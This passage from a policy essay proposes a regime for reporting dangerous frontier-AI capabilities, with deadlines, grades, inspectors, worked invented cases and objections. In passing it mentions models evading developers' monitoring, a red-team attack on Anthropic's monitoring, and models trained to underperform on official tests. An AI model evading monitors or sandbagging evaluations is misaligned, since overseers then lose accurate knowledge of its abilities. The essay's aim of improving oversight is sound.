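| Outside detection | Inspectors, a staff channel and a power to demand answers | US nuclear plants and the WHO |
| Publication | A count every quarter, and a full account 90 days after each notice | The limited delays allowed under Item 1.05 |

Each notice would describe the model, the tests, the results and the safeguards. Google DeepMind's voluntary pledge to inform governments lists similar contents, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the pledge at only 50 per cent because of vague phrases such as "aim to", which a law would have to replace with "must".

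The list of always-reportable capabilities would be short:

- Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.
- Helping someone with basic training to make a known biological or chemical weapon.
- Reliably evading the developer's monitoring.
- Breaking or seriously weakening cryptography in wide use.

A list of notifiable capabilities would avoid debate over whether each one was important enough to report, as listing does for smallpox. But tests of AI models are less conclusive than the laboratory tests that confirm smallpox. *The Closing Window* (2026), which calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, warns that benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk. The rule would therefore leave the tests and thresholds to guidance, and a developer would have to notify unless the upper bound of its model's score was below the threshold.

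Those marks would be rough at first. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, cautions against the analogy with nuclear power and aviation, where thresholds are precise. Engineers in those fields have decades of data on how often parts such as pumps fail, but nobody has similar data for frontier models.

For any other capability, the developer would answer four questions:

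- Could it cause serious harm?
- Is it unexpected, given earlier models and the developer's own forecasts?
- Could people outside the company soon use it, for example after a planned release or a theft?
- Would anyone outside the company need to prepare, such as software makers or hospitals?

The WHO's version missed very little in the study by Edelstein and colleagues, but about 65 per cent of the notices would have been needless. The same error rate might be affordable for AI. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a US coordinator would need about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. If 65 per cent of those were needless, each useful report would cost about $229,000 with 100 reports a year, or $23,000 with 1,000. That is cheap if one report in several years helps to prevent a disaster. Nobody knows how consistently AI engineers would answer these questions, so the office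 should first test the questions on engineers using invented cases, as researchers did with health officials.

The 72 hours would start when any team in the company had reasonable grounds to believe that the model might have the capability. If they started only once a team was certain, the deadline could fall after the model's release, as the Astra case showed. Any team's knowledge would count because OpenAI's leaders did not appreciate the early signs before the Hugging Face intrusion. If the public could already use the model, or a thief might have it, the limit would be 24 hours. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, so developers could retract them without penalty, as nuclear operators can.

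A developer with doubts could also consult the office in confidence. This would help because checking a capability can be a crime, a problem that health ministries rarely face. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of making a controlled substance to prove that a model's design for it works. An office with the right legal powers could arrange the test itself. The deadline for notification would keep running during a consultation, so companies could not use it to delay a notice.

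The office would grade each notice "track", "attend" or "act", terms the US cybersecurity agency uses for software flaws. Each term indicates how the recipient should respond. The grades would still need a rough scale of harm, because one official might take a "high" risk to mean ten expected deaths and another might take it to mean 1,000. Letting developers grade their own notices would repeat a weakness of INES, under which countries rate their own accidents.

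The office would state early grades as "at least" a given level, as the IAEA has advised since Fukushima. Where the harm might be irreversible, it would assign a high grade first and lower it later, as Gomez and colleagues also do in uncertain cases. Revised grades should also cause less confusion than the Fukushima ratings did if specialists see them first.

The testing schedule comes from *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that developers report on the models they use internally every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly. Waiting for a release would be too late because developers may already be using the model internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used an early version of its Mythos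 Preview model internally for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. A regular date also makes a missing report easy to notice, as it does when a listed company fails to publish its quarterly results on time.

Regular testing also helps detect capabilities that grow slowly. Suppose a model's score on a dangerous task rises by four percentage points a quarter, and the guidance requires a new notice after a rise of ten. A developer that compares each score with the last one it reported must notify in the third quarter, when the rise reaches 12 points, but one that compares each score with the previous quarter's will never have to. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, however, that complex tests are expensive and hard to run reliably.

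Finally, the office would station inspectors at each large developer. There is some evidence that outsiders find problems. David Rein of the research group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. But these companies chose to cooperate, and even the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse missed a growing hole in a reactor.

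Employees would need a protected channel to the office, staffed by AI experts. The office could require a company to give a first answer within 24 hours to any credible outside report. Companies would be fined for staying silent or filing false reports, but not for having a capable model.

### Three invented cases

A developer runs its scheduled tests on an unreleased model. By 10:00 on 3 March, the model has broken into five of six well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws. This kind of hacking is on the list, so the developer can notify the office without considering the four questions. The office's staff repeat the test and grade the notice "act".

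Another developer's model is tested on planning the production of a known pathogen, where the pass mark is 25 per cent. It succeeds in 13 of 64 attempts by 12:00 on 10 May. As in the earlier example, the upper bound is above the mark, so the 72-hour period for giving notice starts. The developer can use that time to run more attempts, provided it counts them all. If the success rate is the same after a total of 256 attempts, the developer does not have to give notice.

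But suppose it has completed only 128 attempts by the deadline, with 26 successes. The upper bound is still about 26 per cent, so it must notify. It finishes the remaining attempts a week later and retracts the notice.

In the last case, a company uses an unreleased model to plan the power supply for its data centres. At 09:00 on 2 October, an engineer notices that the model can use public data to identify a few substations that would black out a whole region if they failed together. The list doesn't cover this ability. But the ability could cause serious harm, it is unexpected, and grid operators would need to prepare. The answer to three of the questions is therefore yes, even though nobody outside the company can use the model.

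The company lacks the confidential grid data needed to check the result, so it consults the office, which arranges a test with the operators. The consultation does not extend the deadline. If the engineer's manager doesn't pass the result on, the engineer can report it to the office directly.

| | Hacking | Pathogen planning | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office must know by | 10:00 on 6 March | 12:00 on 13 May | 09:00 on 5 October |
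| First grade | Act | Track | At least attend |
| Who else learns | The cybersecurity agency and the makers of the affected software | Nobody, while the result is uncertain | The energy regulator and grid operators |
| What the quarterly count shows | One notice of a listed capability | One notice, since retracted | One notice of an unlisted capability |
| Full public account, if the notice arrives at the deadline | 4 June | 11 August | 3 January |

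The office could postpone a full account by 30 days at a time, giving written reasons to an outside reviewer. It would probably need such delays for the power grid, because replacing equipment can take years. The public would still know from the count that something had happened, but not what it was.

### If a single project leads the field

A developer that conceals a capability today risks someone else revealing it. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography separately, and Hugging Face noticed the intruder in its own systems. If one company pulled far ahead, or a government merged the leading developers into one project, much of this pressure to disclose would disappear, because there might be no share price to fall and no rival to make the same discovery. A neighbouring country would also have nothing like the Swedish radiation detectors to alert it.

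The lead could also grow without outsiders noticing. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since a release would help their competitors. Tests of public models would then reveal less and less about the strongest ones.

Suppose a developer has three rivals, and each has a 20 per cent chance of finding and revealing the same capability within a year. If the chances are independent, the developer faces a 49 per cent chance of exposure (1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>). Without rivals, that chance falls to zero. Inspectors with a 30 per cent chance of finding the capability and a staff channel with a 20 per cent chance of revealing it would raise it to 44 per cent (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). In the earlier example of a company choosing whether to report, concealment stopped being worthwhile when the chance of exposure reached 25 per cent. The numbers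 are invented, but they show how heavily a rule would have to rely on inspectors and staff when a developer has no rivals.

Inspectors in such a project should bring their own tests and rotate often, because no other outsider could correct them if they grew too close to their hosts. They should also answer to someone who does not run the project. If the government ran it, a national office would in effect be notifying its own employer, so notices should also go to the legislature or a group of allied governments.

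An employee on a secret government project who reported a capability could be prosecuted for revealing classified information, so the law would have to name the people whom staff may safely tell. Neither protection from dismissal nor a financial reward would remove the risk of prosecution.

Fixed publication dates would matter more too, because anyone can notice a missing report without knowing what it would have contained. The project could still publish a bland report on time, so the inspectors should have to sign each report or publish their reasons for refusing. *The Closing Window* also recommends that developers report how much hardware they have. This would reveal the project's scale, which is hard to hide, but not what its models can do.

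### Objections

Developers may object to the cost. Charnock and colleagues did not measure it, but they expect most of it to come from setting up the system, since large developers already write up test results and risk assessments. Delaney and colleagues suggest tying a report's length to how much the risk has changed, so a quarter with little change would need only a short update. The inspectors and the extra testing would probably cost far more than the paperwork. Cost is a weak reason for a company that can afford to train a frontier model to refuse, but the rule should exempt small developers far behind the frontier.

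Alarm is harder to prevent. The December 2026 warnings about encryption unsettled markets even though officials saw no immediate threat, and a quarterly count that jumped from two notices to ten could do the same. Publishing the grades and retractions alongside the count would help. It would also help if notices became routine, because people pay little attention to most of those on the NRC's website. Some alarm is justified, though, if the number of dangerous capabilities really is growing.

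The objection about leaks is the most serious, because the office would hold a list of the most dangerous things AI can do. Companies already worry that governments will fail to protect their secrets. The office should collect only what it needs to grade a notice, and inspectors should read the rest on the developer's premises. Even then, a warning to grid operators or software makers would partly reveal the weakness, as the NSA's advice did. The rule would reduce this risk but not remove it, and for a few findings the office might have to tell only the people making the repair.

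Developers could also game the thresholds, for example by training a model to do badly on the official test while leaving the underlying skill intact. Inspectors with unpublished tests would make this harder, and the four questions would catch some abilities that a developer had kept off the list. People who must disclose what they find may also stop looking, a concern METR has raised about disclosures of companies' internal practices. The duty to test addresses this problem for known dangers, but it does less for unexpected ones like the power-grid case, where the company learns of the ability only because an engineer is curious enough to look.
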